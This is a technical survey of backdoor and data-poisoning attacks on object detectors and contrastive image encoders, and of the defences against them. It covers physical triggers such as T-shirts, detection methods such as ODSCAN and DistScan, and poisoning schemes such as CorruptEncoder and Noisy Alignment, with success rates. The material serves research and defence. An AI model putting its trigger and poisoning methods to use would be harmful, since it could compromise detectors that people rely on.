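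Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested traffic signs and vehicles and found that backdoors planted with synthetic triggers, as in BadDet, carry over poorly to real objects. They then designed Morph, an attack for physical triggers. In their videos of the attack, detectors misidentify give-way signs and 80 km/h signs as 110 km/h signs, and cars as motorcycles. Other videos, on the project page *MORPHING backdoor attack method and in the wild test dataset*, show stop signs, T-junction signs and others going undetected.

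Videos show that an attack can work, but not how often. The re-tests by Dunnett and colleagues give a better idea of the gap. For plain BadDet, it was much wider on FCOS than on DINO. Morph did worse than BadDet+ on most measures in these re-tests.

Clothing has given much higher attack success rates (ASR). Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, used ordinary T-shirts costing about $3.50 each as triggers to make detectors miss the wearer. They tested four detectors on 19 videos, about 11,800 frames in total, with varying distance, angle, lighting, movement and number of people. For YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet, average ASR was above 98% in nearly all of six general scenarios. Distance and lighting mattered most, because they determine how well the camera captures the shirt.

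These results fit the DETOUR findings on varied training. The poisoned data came from 552 images in a collection of real photographs, so the training images probably showed the shirt with real creases and shadows and at real distances. The shirt also covers most of a person's upper body, so it remains visible at distances where a small sticker would shrink to a few pixels. However, the evidence is weaker than the count of 11,800 frames suggests, because neighbouring frames in a video are nearly identical and the test is closer to 19 cases.

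Ma and colleagues found that data poisoning alone did not work well on Faster R-CNN, even at a poisoning rate of 3%. When they also changed the loss function, average ASR reached up to 94% with the same poisoned data. They conclude that two-stage detectors are less vulnerable. The BadDet results do not support this as a general rule, because disappearance attacks on COCO succeeded more often on Faster R-CNN than on YOLOv3. Chan and colleagues poisoned far more of the images in BadDet, so Faster R-CNN may need more poisoned examples.

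*Physical Backdoor* (Yin et al., 2024) attacks detectors that use thermal cameras, with temperature as the trigger. It reports almost no gap between its best digital and physical results, with an ASR of up to 98.21% in digital tests and 98.38% at a real traffic intersection and in a car park, though the averages may differ more. A thermal camera records heat, so printed colours and daylight probably matter less than they do for an ordinary camera.

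### Why an invisible trigger fails in front of a camera

Much research on classifier backdoors concerns triggers that people cannot see, because a person might check the training data or the test image. Such triggers also work on detectors if the attacker can edit the digital image. In Shin's attack, the attacker trains the detector together with a small network that computes a faint pattern for each image. A mask limits the pattern to the chosen region, and no pixel changes by more than 1% of the brightness range for YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, or 2% for Faster R-CNN.

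| ASR on VOC (%) | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappearance | 98.3 | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| Misclassification | 95.0 | 96.5 | 96.2 |
| Generation | 87.1 | 95.2 | 93.4 |

Clean mAP fell by at most 1.2 points. Shin notes that a faint trigger is harder to hide in detection than in classification. A classifier attack usually changes the whole image evenly, but a pattern confined to one bounding box can leave a visible edge, especially against a plain wall or clear sky.

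None of this transfers to a real scene. A 1% change is about 2.5 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and sensor noise and image compression routinely change pixels by that much. A shadow that halves the light on a printed pattern also roughly halves the pattern's contrast, to little more than one level, which a camera that stores whole levels may not record. Shin's pattern also depends on the image, so an attacker would have to know the photograph before the camera took it. AnywhereDoor's faint tiles have a similar problem, and Dunnett and colleagues point out that AnywhereDoor gives no practical way to deploy them.

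Training with a faint trigger can also fail while the attack appears successful. When DETOUR trained DETR with very weak added patterns, ASR was high across the whole image, but the detector's accuracy in labelling objects in clean images fell from above 90% to between 40% and 60%. DETOUR suggests that DETR could not detect the pattern, so it could not distinguish poisoned images from clean ones and learned to label objects "person" in general. The high ASR would then come from this general mislabelling, which ASR alone cannot reveal.

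The trigger in the poisoned images does not have to look like the physical trigger. Doan and colleagues report that Morph can plant a backdoor using invisible triggers in the training data and later activate it with a visible physical object. A person checking the data set is then less likely to notice the triggers, and the camera only has to capture the visible object.

### Everyday objects and arrangements of objects

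On a street, a trigger can be fully visible as long as nobody finds it odd. A T-shirt or a mug looks ordinary, unlike a chessboard patch on a car. Chan and colleagues also tried pictures of a watermelon, a sun and a Pokéball as triggers, and the results were almost the same as with the chessboard. They inserted the pictures digitally, so the experiment shows only that the choice of pattern hardly matters, not that a real watermelon would work.

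Some attacks use a relationship between ordinary objects as the trigger, instead of a single object. *CIS-BA* (2025) and *Phantom* (2026) both do this. *Phantom* uses interactions between objects to exploit non-maximum suppression (NMS), which can delete a correct box when a more confident box in the wrong place overlaps it. *Phantom* reports misclassified, misplaced, invented and missing objects in both digital and physical tests.

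An arrangement of objects, such as an umbrella above a person's head, tolerates changes in distance better than a patch. As the camera moves away, the objects shrink together and keep their relative positions. The detector can also already recognise both objects in different light and from different sides. A change of angle can still break the trigger, because two objects that appear to touch in one view may appear separated in another.

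| Trigger | How the attacker activates it | What tends to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Sticks it on an object | Distance, blur, light |
| Everyday object | Wears it or places it in the scene | Distance and poor light, though less than for a patch |
| Near-invisible pattern | Edits the digital image | Almost any camera |
| Arrangement of objects | Brings ordinary objects together | Angles that hide the relationship |

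Ordinary objects used as triggers can also set off the backdoor by accident. Ma and colleagues therefore filmed people in shirts of the same style but different colours, to see whether the detector would miss the wearers too.

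## Why classifier defences miss backdoored detectors

A backdoor usually leaves traces in a classifier. A small pattern makes the model assign almost any image to the target class, the prediction for a triggered image hardly changes when the rest of the picture does, and some neurons respond mainly to the trigger. Well-known defences such as Neural Cleanse, STRIP and pruning look for these traces, but they were designed for models that give one answer per image. Backdoored detectors often contain similar traces spread over thousands of candidate boxes, and some attacks remove the traces altogether.

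### Rebuilding the trigger

Neural Cleanse (2019) tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model and a few clean images. For a class t, it searches for a mask m and a pattern p that minimise

L( f((1 − m) ⊗ x + m ⊗ p), t ) + Σ m

Here f is the classifier, L its classification loss for class t, and Σ m the size of the mask. The result is the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign clean images to class t. Making a classifier without a backdoor label every photograph "speed limit" takes a large patch. If a tiny patch is enough for a single class, that class is probably an attacker's target.

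In a classifier, the search for a trigger needs only a target class because the model has only one output to change. In a detector, the defender also has to guess which object the attack affects, where the trigger sits and where the false box should appear. A 300 by 300 pixel image contains about two billion possible boxes, and Cheng and colleagues point out that a naive search would have to try every trigger position with every target box and every class. The confidence filter and NMS are also yes-or-no steps, so they give the search no gradient to follow. In tests, several classifier scanners took an average of 50 hours per detector.

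*ODSCAN*, their own method, keeps the idea of Neural Cleanse and shrinks the search in four steps:

1. It pastes random patches on or near objects and records which wrong classes gain most. It keeps the five most suspicious pairs of victim and target class, with "background" allowed as either.
2. For each pair, it optimises a patch near the victim object, using the candidate boxes that exist before filtering and NMS.
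3. It gradually gives more weight to boxes whose score for the target class is already rising, because a real trigger affects only a few boxes and the rest would swamp them.
4. It reports a backdoor only if the patch works on at least 60% of images with a confidence of at least 0.8. Clean detectors also have patches that fool them, but usually with lower confidence.

Cheng and colleagues tested this on models from TrojAI, a backdoor-scanning competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Neural Cleanse, adapted to detectors, caught 34.9% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 19.9% of the clean ones. Three later trigger searches did about as badly, with overall accuracies between 56% and 62%. ODSCAN caught 95.4% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 5.9% of the clean ones.

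Round 13 of the competition included four kinds of attack and several architectures and data sets. ODSCAN scored a ROC-AUC of 0.926 in that round, and the best alternative scored 0.763. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing scores 0.5. In the simpler round 10, ODSCAN came second, scoring 0.951 to the winner's 0.963. These scores come from the competition's test server, so they are stronger evidence than scores on models that the researchers trained themselves.

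The gain over Neural Cleanse suggests that Neural Cleanse failed on TrojAI because it searched too many places, even though there was a small trigger to find. Dunnett and colleagues object that ODSCAN still assumes a specific victim class, whereas attacks such as BadDet affect objects of any class. But a trigger that changes every class also changes whichever class the scanner tests, so the objection is not decisive. In their own test on global misclassification, Cheng and colleagues classified 95–100% of models correctly, with ten clean and ten backdoored models for each architecture.

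### Testing whether a prediction is too stable

STRIP works on a suspicious image instead of the model. It blends the image with many others and measures how much the prediction varies, using entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum is over the class probabilities p. A prediction split evenly between two classes has an entropy of 0.69, and one that gives 98% to a single class has an entropy of 0.10. Blending spreads an ordinary classifier's prediction across more classes, which raises the entropy. If a strong trigger remains visible, a backdoored classifier keeps predicting the target class and the entropy stays low.

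A detector has one such prediction for every box. Chan and colleagues adapted STRIP in 2022 by averaging the entropy over all boxes, which can hide the low entropy of a triggered box. Suppose an image contains nine ordinary boxes, each with an entropy of 0.55, and one triggered box with an entropy of 0.10. The average is 0.505, which looks normal. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the adapted STRIP missed at least 30% of poisoned images for each of the four BadDet attacks.

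Detector Cleanse tests each box separately. It blends the box with 100 regions from clean objects, averages the entropy of the resulting class predictions, and flags the image if any box's average falls outside a normal range. A generated or relabelled object should have unusually low entropy because the trigger still determines its class after blending. In a disappearance attack, entropy should be unusually high because the trigger weakens the true class.

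Chan and colleagues tested it on Faster R-CNN with 500 clean and 500 poisoned VOC images. Their reported accuracy, miss rate and false alarm rate add up to 100% for each attack, so both error rates are shares of all 1,000 images. The table doubles them to give the miss rate as a share of the poisoned images and the false alarm rate as a share of the clean images.

| Attack | Accuracy (%) | Poisoned images missed (%) | Clean images flagged (%) |
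|---|---|---|---|
| Object generation | 91.0 | 8.2 | 9.8 |
| Regional misclassification | 88.6 | 12.4 | 10.4 |
| Object disappearance | 87.3 | 15.4 | 10.0 |

Global misclassification was hardest, with an accuracy of 82.6%. If the STRIP figures were calculated in the same way, STRIP missed at least 60% of poisoned images and flagged 10% of clean ones.

Checking every box makes false alarms on clean images more likely. The normal range covers about two standard deviations on either side of the mean, so roughly 5% of clean boxes fall outside it. If the boxes in an image were independent, a clean image with seven boxes would raise a false alarm about 28% of the time.

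A later method, TRACE, also uses stability but changes the scene instead of the object. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* that detectors rely on context, giving a car on a road a higher score than the same car in a volcanic crater. Triggers appear in all kinds of scenes in the poisoned data, so the detector learns to recognise them whatever surrounds them.

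TRACE blends background pictures faintly into the test image and measures how much the detector's confidence in each object varies. In one example with 50 backgrounds at 15% opacity, the detector reported a trigger as a person, and its confidence had a variance of 0.008, far below that for real objects. Confidence in stop signs is also very stable because they all look alike, so TRACE compares unusually stable objects with a reference picture of their class and ignores those that match closely.

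This test cannot reveal a disappearance trigger, because the trigger leaves no box whose confidence can be measured. TRACE therefore runs a second test, which adds foreground patches to the image. Detections stay fairly steady in clean images but vary more in images with a disappearance trigger. Classifiers do not need this second test because they always output a class.

Zhang and colleagues tested TRACE on COCO, VOC and synthetic traffic signs against seven attacks, including all four from BadDet. They report a 30% improvement in ROC-AUC over earlier defences. All seven attacks were strong, so the result does not cover weak backdoors.

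TRACE did markedly worse on the clean-image backdoor, whose trigger is a combination of ordinary objects. SCALE-UP, a classifier defence that brightens the image and checks whether the prediction survives, did exceptionally badly there, according to the TRACE paper's supplementary material. The paper suggests that triggered images, which are usually more stable than clean ones, become less stable in this attack. That would be a property of the trigger, which depends on natural objects just as clean predictions do.

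Scanning the model may avoid this problem. In a test by Cheng and colleagues with clean-image backdoors, ODSCAN correctly classified 95–100% of models, apparently by reconstructing a patch that resembles one of the trigger objects. But the test used only synthetic images and 20 models per setting.

### Pruning and repair

Pruning assumes that a backdoor uses neurons that clean images rarely activate. The defender runs clean images through the model, removes the least active neurons and checks whether accuracy holds. In convolutional networks, the defender usually removes whole channels, which are the feature maps that a layer produces. Dunnett and colleagues note that most pruning defences depend on this channel structure and do not transfer easily to transformer detectors.

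Architecture is only part of the difficulty. Chan and colleagues argue that a defender needs triggered images and knowledge of the attacker's goal to check whether pruning has removed the backdoor. Pruning also lowers the accuracy of some detectors, including one with an AnywhereDoor backdoor. Some forms of pruning may still remove detector backdoors, but removing channels is a poor way to repair a model that also has to locate objects precisely.

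Another way to repair classifiers is adversarial fine-tuning. The defender repeatedly finds a small change to a clean image that makes the model fail, then trains the model to answer correctly anyway:

min over θ of max over δ of L( f_θ(x + δ), y )

Here θ is the model's weights, δ is the change to the image and y is the true label. In a backdoored model, the search for δ tends to find changes that exploit the same shortcut as the trigger, so correcting the model's errors on them weakens the backdoor.

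Dunnett and colleagues identify two problems with using this on a detector. One is dilution, which they also blamed for the weakness of older disappearance attacks. The other is that the defender does not know whether to look for a change that raises the score of one wrong class or one that lowers the scores of every class. Their version calculates both changes, gives more weight to whichever is closer to succeeding, and adds a repair loss for the object's own boxes. On FCOS, YOLOv5 and DINO, it reduced attack success and preserved correct detections better than the classifier versions. It does not cover object generation attacks because they target empty background.

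### Comparing modules and counting classes

Two other defences for detectors use information that a classifier does not have. Module inconsistency analysis (2024) compares the two stages of Faster R-CNN. If a backdoor affects only one stage, the two should disagree more often than in a clean detector. The method works only on two-stage detectors, and its repair step needs triggered images as well as clean ones.

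*DistScan*, which Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, counts the candidate boxes predicted for each class before NMS removes duplicates. A detector trained on 60% people and 10% buses should predict people and buses in roughly those proportions. Wang and colleagues found that backdoor training distorts the proportions even on images without a trigger. Misclassification and generation attacks raise the count of the target class, while disappearance attacks lower it.

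DistScan measures the distortion with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let P be the predicted shares of the classes, Q their shares in the training data, and M the average of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

The divergence is zero when the class shares are identical. If the training data contain 60% people, 30% cars and 10% buses, and the detector predicts 80%, 15% and 5%, the divergence is 0.024. The defence flags the model if the divergence exceeds a threshold.

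The test used 288 detectors, of which 72 were clean. The others had a scene-level backdoor: Sponge, Blinding or global misclassification. The table shows the share of Faster R-CNN models that each method classified correctly. Half the models in each row were clean, so a method that calls every model clean scores 50%.

| Attack and data set | DistScan (%) | Module inconsistency (%) | ODSCAN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
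| Sponge, VOC | 97.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Sponge, COCO | 91.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Blinding, VOC | 100.0 | 88.9 | 50.0 |
| Blinding, COCO | 94.4 | 77.8 | 50.0 |
| Global misclassification, VOC | 91.7 | 86.1 | 50.0 |
| Global misclassification, COCO | 100.0 | 58.3 | 50.0 |

DistScan averaged 97.0% across all settings, including YOLOv5. Its claimed 27.32-point lead is over module inconsistency analysis and applies only to Faster R-CNN.

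ODSCAN flagged no model on either architecture. This fits the design of Sponge, which has no particular target class to search for. For global misclassification, it contradicts the 95–100% that Cheng and colleagues measured, even though both tests included Faster R-CNN. The tests used different data sets and perhaps different software. Wang and colleagues describe ODSCAN as searching only for single-colour patches, but in the original experiments it optimised whole patterns and recovered a picture of a traffic sign, though it was given the target class. The failure to flag any model is therefore weak evidence that ODSCAN cannot find global misclassification attacks.

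Module inconsistency analysis had an accuracy of 50% on Sponge and a ROC-AUC of 0.00, which means that every backdoored model looked less suspicious than every clean one. An uninformative measure would have a ROC-AUC of about 0.5. Wang and colleagues explain that Sponge corrupts both stages, so the two no longer disagree. If so, unusually strong agreement is itself a sign of the attack, and a rule that flagged it instead of disagreement would have separated these models perfectly.

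DistScan has weaknesses too. On COCO, its accuracy on Faster R-CNN fell from 95.4% to 67.6% when its filter for low-confidence boxes was raised from 0.0005 to 0.001, and to 68.5% when it used ordinary photographs instead of cropped objects. Wang and colleagues also chose the detection threshold that gave the best accuracy on the test models, although they describe a way to set it from clean models alone. The defender must know how often each class occurred in the training data, even though the model comes from an untrusted supplier in their scenario.

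Attacks on single objects are harder for DistScan to detect. A second test added object generation, regional misclassification and disappearance attacks, along with the YOLOv8 and DETR detectors. DistScan's mean ROC-AUC there was 0.87, compared with about 0.97 in the first test. ODSCAN scored 0.58 and module inconsistency analysis 0.73. Scene-level attacks distort many classes at once, which hides them from a search for one victim and one target but makes them easier to find by counting.

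### Cleaning the image before detection

*ODPure*, from September 2026, tries to destroy the trigger while keeping the image usable. It makes 45 damaged copies of each image, using 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and snow, at three strengths each. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, then restores each copy, and the detector processes all 45. ODPure groups nearby boxes of the same class, discards groups with fewer than about ten boxes, and keeps the most confident box from each remaining group. Real objects tend to reappear in many copies, whereas the trigger's effect is inconsistent across them.

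The researchers tested YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN on VOC and COCO. Before the defence, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 50% and 100%. The table gives the range of ASR after the defence across the four combinations of detector and data set.

| Attack | Chessboard trigger (%) | Poké Ball trigger (%) | Plain white trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | 1.5–17.4 | 19.8–46.0 | 52.9–72.6 |
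| Disappearance | 18.9–28.0 | 17.8–35.1 | 24.4–56.4 |
| Generation | 0.0 | 6.7–29.2 | 37.0–57.0 |

With the chessboard trigger, the defence removed every false object but still left about a fifth to a quarter of the hidden objects undetected. Plain white patches were the hardest to remove because they have no fine texture for the damage to destroy. The main text reports an ASR reduction of over 60% even for these patches, but the detailed results show relative reductions of 22% to 56%.

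The ODPure paper also tests a classifier defence, ZIP, which cleans images with a diffusion model. Against a misclassification attack on YOLOv5, ZIP cut the ASR from 94.6% to 2.8%, and ODPure cut it to 1.5%. However, mAP was only 30.6 after ZIP, compared with 52.0 after ODPure. The paper calls ZIP's score a collapse from 52.8, the detector's score on clean images. The undefended detector scored 0.4 on triggered images, so ZIP recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. ZIP's weakness is that cleaning strong enough to remove a trigger also blurs the edges that a detector needs to place its boxes.

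ODPure takes about 15 seconds to clean one image on an RTX 3090 graphics card. One second of video at 30 frames per second would take seven and a half minutes, so ODPure is better suited to checking stored images than to driving.

The experiments did not include clean-image backdoors or triggers made from an arrangement of objects. A restoration model that preserves ordinary objects would probably also preserve a T-shirt or umbrella used as a trigger, whether the image then goes to a detector or a classifier.

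## Linking a trigger to a target without labels

The detector attacks all relied on annotations, whether the attacker falsified them or left somebody else's correct ones unchanged. An encoder trained on images alone uses no annotations, so an attacker who adds pictures to the collection a developer gathers from the web cannot attach a class to any of them.

### A false label has nothing to act on

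A BadNets poison might be a photograph of a horse with a patch on it and the label "bird". A classifier learns from it because its loss compares the prediction with the label. A contrastive loss compares two crops of the photograph with each other and with crops of other photographs, without using the label. If both crops show some of the horse and the patch, training pulls together two vectors that both represent a horse with a patch, so any link that forms is between the patch and horses.

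A patch cannot become linked to one class if it appears on photographs of every class. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of patching in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, using ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. They put a patch on about 6,500 randomly chosen images, 5% of the data, and trained an encoder with MoCo v2, which uses negative pairs as SimCLR does. A linear probe on that encoder classified 41.7% of triggered images correctly, compared with 46.6% for a clean encoder. This was a mild drop, and the attacker could not control which wrong class the probe predicted.

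To target a class, the attacker has to choose which images carry the trigger. Li and colleagues point out that contrastive attacks therefore often take their images from the target class only, as clean-label attacks on classifiers do. The trigger is more useful to a contrastive encoder than to a classifier, which can already recognise a correctly labelled bird without it. The encoder has to pick out the matching view of an image from among the negatives, and a patch that appears in both views and in almost none of the negatives makes that easy.

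### SSL-Backdoor puts the trigger on the target class

Saha and colleagues' SSL-Backdoor uses a BadNets patch without a false label. They pasted a patch of 50 by 50 pixels at a random place on half of the training images of one class, such as Rottweilers. That was about 650 images, which is only 0.5% of ImageNet-100 because the dataset has 100 classes.

They then trained a linear probe on 1% of the labelled images and counted false positives, which are triggered images that the probe wrongly assigned to the target class. ImageNet-100 has 50 validation images per class, so 4,950 images could become false positives. The table gives averages over ten combinations of target class and trigger.

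| Training method | False positives, clean encoder | False positives, backdoored encoder | Share of 4,950 images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 | 9 |
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 | 29 |
| MSF | 13 | 830 | 17 |
| Jigsaw | 47 | 58 | 1 |
| RotNet | 49 | 63 | 1 |

MSF is related to BYOL. Jigsaw and RotNet are older methods. Jigsaw trains a network to put shuffled pieces of an image in order, and RotNet trains it to predict how far an image has been rotated. Neither pulls two views together, and neither picked up the backdoor. This suggests that pulling views together creates the backdoor. But the Jigsaw and RotNet encoders were also much weaker, with a clean accuracy of about 20%, and may have learned little about any class.

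Saha and colleagues concluded that the attack needs the trigger in both views. In their account, the patch hardly varies, so the encoder easily learns to detect it, and because it occurs only with Rottweilers, it becomes part of a Rottweiler's context. They also tested an alternative explanation, that some crops contain the patch and others miss it, so training links the patch to whatever the other crop shows. When they always took one view from the patched photograph and the other from a clean copy, false positives fell from 461 to 52.

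However, the experiment does not rule out a link between separate crops, because the patched view usually still showed part of the dog. The encoder could match the two views by the dog and learn to ignore the patch, as it learns to ignore a shift in colour. If one view contained the trigger but no dog, the encoder would have only the trigger to match with the other view.

The same researchers also attacked the full ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, by adding the trigger patch to every Rottweiler image. The five classes with the most false positives were all dog breeds, and the researchers list Doberman first and Rottweiler last. The attack moves triggered images to a region of the encoder's vector space. The encoder has no "Rottweiler" output, so a classifier that somebody else trains later determines which class that region belongs to.

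### Separate crops for the object and the trigger

The attack in *PoisonedEncoder* (2022) originally used no trigger, because its goal was to have particular clean images misclassified. According to Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, the attacker joins such an image to an image of the target class, side by side or one above the other. When each of the two random crops shows a different one of the joined images, training pulls the crops' vectors together. Later researchers adapted the attack to triggers.

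A one-dimensional example shows how often the wanted pair occurs. Suppose the poisoned picture is a strip of length 2. The target object fills the left half, from 0 to 1, and the trigger sits in the middle of the right half, from 1.4 to 1.6. Each crop has length 0.5 and starts at a random point between 0 and 1.5.

- A crop shows only the object if it starts between 0 and 0.5. The probability is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3.
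- A crop shows the whole trigger and none of the object if it starts between 1.1 and 1.4. The probability is 0.3/1.5, or 0.2.

Either crop can be the one with the trigger, so the probability of getting the wanted pair is 2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 13%. Training on 650 such pictures for 300 rounds would produce 195,000 pairs of crops, about 26,000 of which would link the trigger to the object. If the object filled the whole strip, as it nearly does in some SSL-Backdoor images, the probability would be zero because every crop with the trigger would also show the object.

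Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, built their attack, CorruptEncoder, around this probability. For a real picture they write it as

p = (1/S) ∫ p₁(s) p₂(s) ds

where s is the side of a square crop, p₁ the probability that a crop of that size lies inside the object, and p₂ the probability that it contains the whole trigger and none of the object. S is the picture's shorter side, and all crop sizes up to S are equally likely. The formula gives the probability for one order of the two crops. In the best layout, the object is in a corner, the trigger is in the middle of the remaining space, and the picture is about twice as large as the object. The strip has this layout.

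CorruptEncoder cuts objects out of a few photographs, called reference images, and pastes them onto unrelated backgrounds so that training doesn't link the trigger to the scenery in those photographs. The attacker needs about three reference images, whereas SSL-Backdoor needs hundreds of images of the target class.

The attack may fail even if the encoder links the trigger perfectly to the reference object, because a downstream classifier might misclassify the object itself if its vector lies at the edge of its class. An extended version, CorruptEncoder+, also joins different photographs of the target class into single pictures, so that training pulls the reference object's vector towards the rest of its class.

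In the 2022 tests with MoCo v2 on 100 ImageNet classes, CorruptEncoder had an attack success rate (ASR) of 96.2%, compared with 76.7% for PoisonedEncoder and 5.5% for SSL-Backdoor. Its ASR was between 72% and 90% when the downstream task used other data sets. These figures come from the paper that proposed CorruptEncoder, and later tests gave much lower ones.

### Triggers built to survive augmentation

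Cropping can cut off a trigger patch, and the other changes used to create a view, such as blur and colour shifts, can distort it. Dai and colleagues explain that the attack CTRL (2023) instead alters a few frequency components in the image's colour channels, which spreads a faint pattern over the whole picture. Any crop then contains some of the pattern, so the trigger is in both views.

CTRL adds this pattern to images of the target class. Its mechanism rests on an approximation, that the vector of a poisoned image is a mixture of the vectors of the clean image x and the trigger r:

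f(poisoned) = (1 − w) f(x) + w f(r)

The similarity between two views of the poisoned image then has three parts, where x⁺ and r⁺ are the clean image and the trigger in the second view:

(1 − w)² f(x)·f(x⁺) + w² f(r)·f(r⁺) + w(1 − w) [ f(x)·f(r⁺) + f(r)·f(x⁺) ]

With w = 0.3, the weights are 0.49, 0.09 and 0.21. Training raises the whole sum, and can do so by increasing the bracket, which measures how similar the trigger is to the target class. The poisoned images end up among the clean images of the target class, an overlap called entanglement.

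Whether this works depends on which augmentations the victim uses. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, tested CTRL on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes. Its attack success rate was between 11% and 22% with the usual augmentations, and rose to between 40% and 81% when they removed Gaussian blur. An attacker who can only add images to a collection can't control whether the victim blurs them.

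BLTO (2024) accounts for the augmentations when designing the trigger. The attacker alternates between training a surrogate contrastive encoder on poisoned data and training a second network that generates the trigger. The second network adjusts the trigger so that the surrogate maps augmented images containing it close to augmented images of the target class. The attacker hopes the trigger will also work on the victim's encoder.

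Chen and colleagues found that the resulting trigger made clean CIFAR-10 encoders produce the target class for 80–90% of images. BLTO's 99% ASR on CIFAR-10 is therefore mostly the effect of a pattern that already resembles the target class, as in an ordinary adversarial attack. They subtracted the clean encoder's rate, which left between 9 and 18 percentage points. This correction somewhat understates the backdoor's effect. If the trigger already fools a clean encoder on 86% of images, a backdoor can add at most 14 points, and BLTO added 13.

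A trigger's ability to survive augmentation can matter even without a downstream classifier. In *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) attack systems that sort unlabelled images into groups. They argue that training repeatedly aligns a trigger that persists across views, and that the grouping part of the loss then reinforces the link. Because the groups have no names, the attacker aims to put images in the wrong group or to distort the groups.

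### Noisy Alignment and its two-part explanation

Chen and colleagues started from the observation that attackers with training control do much better than attackers who can only poison data. An attacker who controls training can add a term to the loss that pulls any triggered image directly towards images of the target class:

loss = 1 − cos(v, u)

Here v is the vector of a triggered image of some other class, say a panda, and u is the vector of a reference image, scaled to length one. Chen and colleagues split v into a part along u and a remainder at right angles to it:

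v = a u + v⊥, with a = v·u

cos(v, u) = a / √(a² + ‖v⊥‖²)

The loss falls when a grows, which they call alignment, and when v⊥ shrinks, which they call noise compression because v⊥ holds the panda's own features. They argue that earlier poisoning attacks achieve alignment but not compression.

The algebra does not support two separate effects. If v also has length one, then a² + ‖v⊥‖² = 1 and the cosine is a, so a and ‖v⊥‖ can only change together. When a rises from 0.6 to 0.8, ‖v⊥‖ has to fall from 0.8 to 0.6, and the loss falls from 0.4 to 0.2. If v does not have unit length, the cosine still depends only on the ratio of ‖v⊥‖ to a, which determines the angle between v and u. Chen and colleagues also report that the poisoned vectors collapse in the directions at right angles to u, but successful alignment alone would produce that collapse.

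The practical idea is easier to justify. Their attack, Noisy Alignment, joins a whole reference image of the target class to a whole "shadow image", which can be of any class and has the trigger in its centre. In the strip example, the shadow image fills the half around the trigger, and the wanted pair of crops still has a probability of 13%. If the shadow image shows a panda, one crop in that pair contains the trigger on part of the panda, and the other contains part of the target object. The encoder has to match the two crops despite the panda. The attacker needs it to do the same at test time, when the trigger sits on a picture of something else.

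CorruptEncoder already puts its trigger on random backgrounds, so the difference is one of degree. In Chen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, using more shadow images helped up to a point, which fits the idea that the encoder needs training on varied content to learn to ignore it. A direct test would change only the shadow images, but Chen and colleagues' comparison with CorruptEncoder changes several things at once.

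### The attacks in one comparison

Chen and colleagues ran the attacks on ImageNet-100 with about 650 poisoned images (0.5% of the data), a ResNet-18 encoder and a linear probe. They used four contrastive methods, including SimSiam, which, like BYOL, uses no negative pairs. The table gives ASR in percent.

| Attack | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 50.9 | 70.2 | 51.2 | 33.9 |
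| CTRL | 1.1 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CorruptEncoder+ | 55.1 | 20.4 | 26.1 | 42.1 |
| BLTO | 45.1 | 77.6 | 31.6 | 51.0 |
| BLTO minus the clean encoder's rate | 34.0 | 47.1 | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| Noisy Alignment | 84.8 | 71.4 | 97.1 | 64.8 |

They left out PoisonedEncoder. Its only high figures for a trigger come from the CorruptEncoder tests of 2022.

Noisy Alignment had the highest ASR on three of the four methods. On BYOL, BLTO did better unless one subtracts the clean encoder's rate, and SSL-Backdoor was only 1.2 points behind. Noisy Alignment also had the advantage of more reference images than CorruptEncoder. It used about 650, the same as the number of poisoned images, while Zhang and colleagues designed CorruptEncoder for a handful, and Chen and colleagues ran it with the reference images supplied with it.

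A supervised classifier trained on the SSL-Backdoor images had an attack success rate of 24.8%, lower than any of the four contrastive encoders, so training without labels did not protect the encoders. On CIFAR-10 the classifier's rate was higher, at 80.9% compared with 40% to 69% for the encoders.

Chen and colleagues report poisoning about 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, at a rate of 0.5%, but the dataset has 50,000 training images, so 2,500 would be 5%. The actual dose is therefore uncertain. Noisy Alignment reached between 73% and 86% on CIFAR-10. It scored higher than BadEncoder, an attack that controls training, on three of the four methods, although Chen and colleagues treat such attacks as an upper limit.

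One encoder can also contain several backdoors. When Noisy Alignment used a different trigger for each target class on SimSiam, its ASR was about 97–98% for two classes, about 97% for three and 93–94% for four.

Longer training can weaken the link. In three CorruptEncoder runs, ASR reached 60–80% within the first 50 to 100 rounds of training and then often declined. Training keeps pushing vectors apart after the encoder has learned the main features, and Chen and colleagues suspect that this weakens the link between the trigger and the reference object. They report ASR at the end of training, so their figures are lower than the peak.

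### Keeping the trigger and the object in the same crop

If separate crops carry the backdoor, then changing how the program crops should remove it. Chen and colleagues tested this on Noisy Alignment.

| Cropping during training | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual random crops | 66.1 | 82.3 |
| Every crop keeps at least 80% of the image | 42.9 | 0.5 |
| No random cropping | 36.1 | 0.9 |

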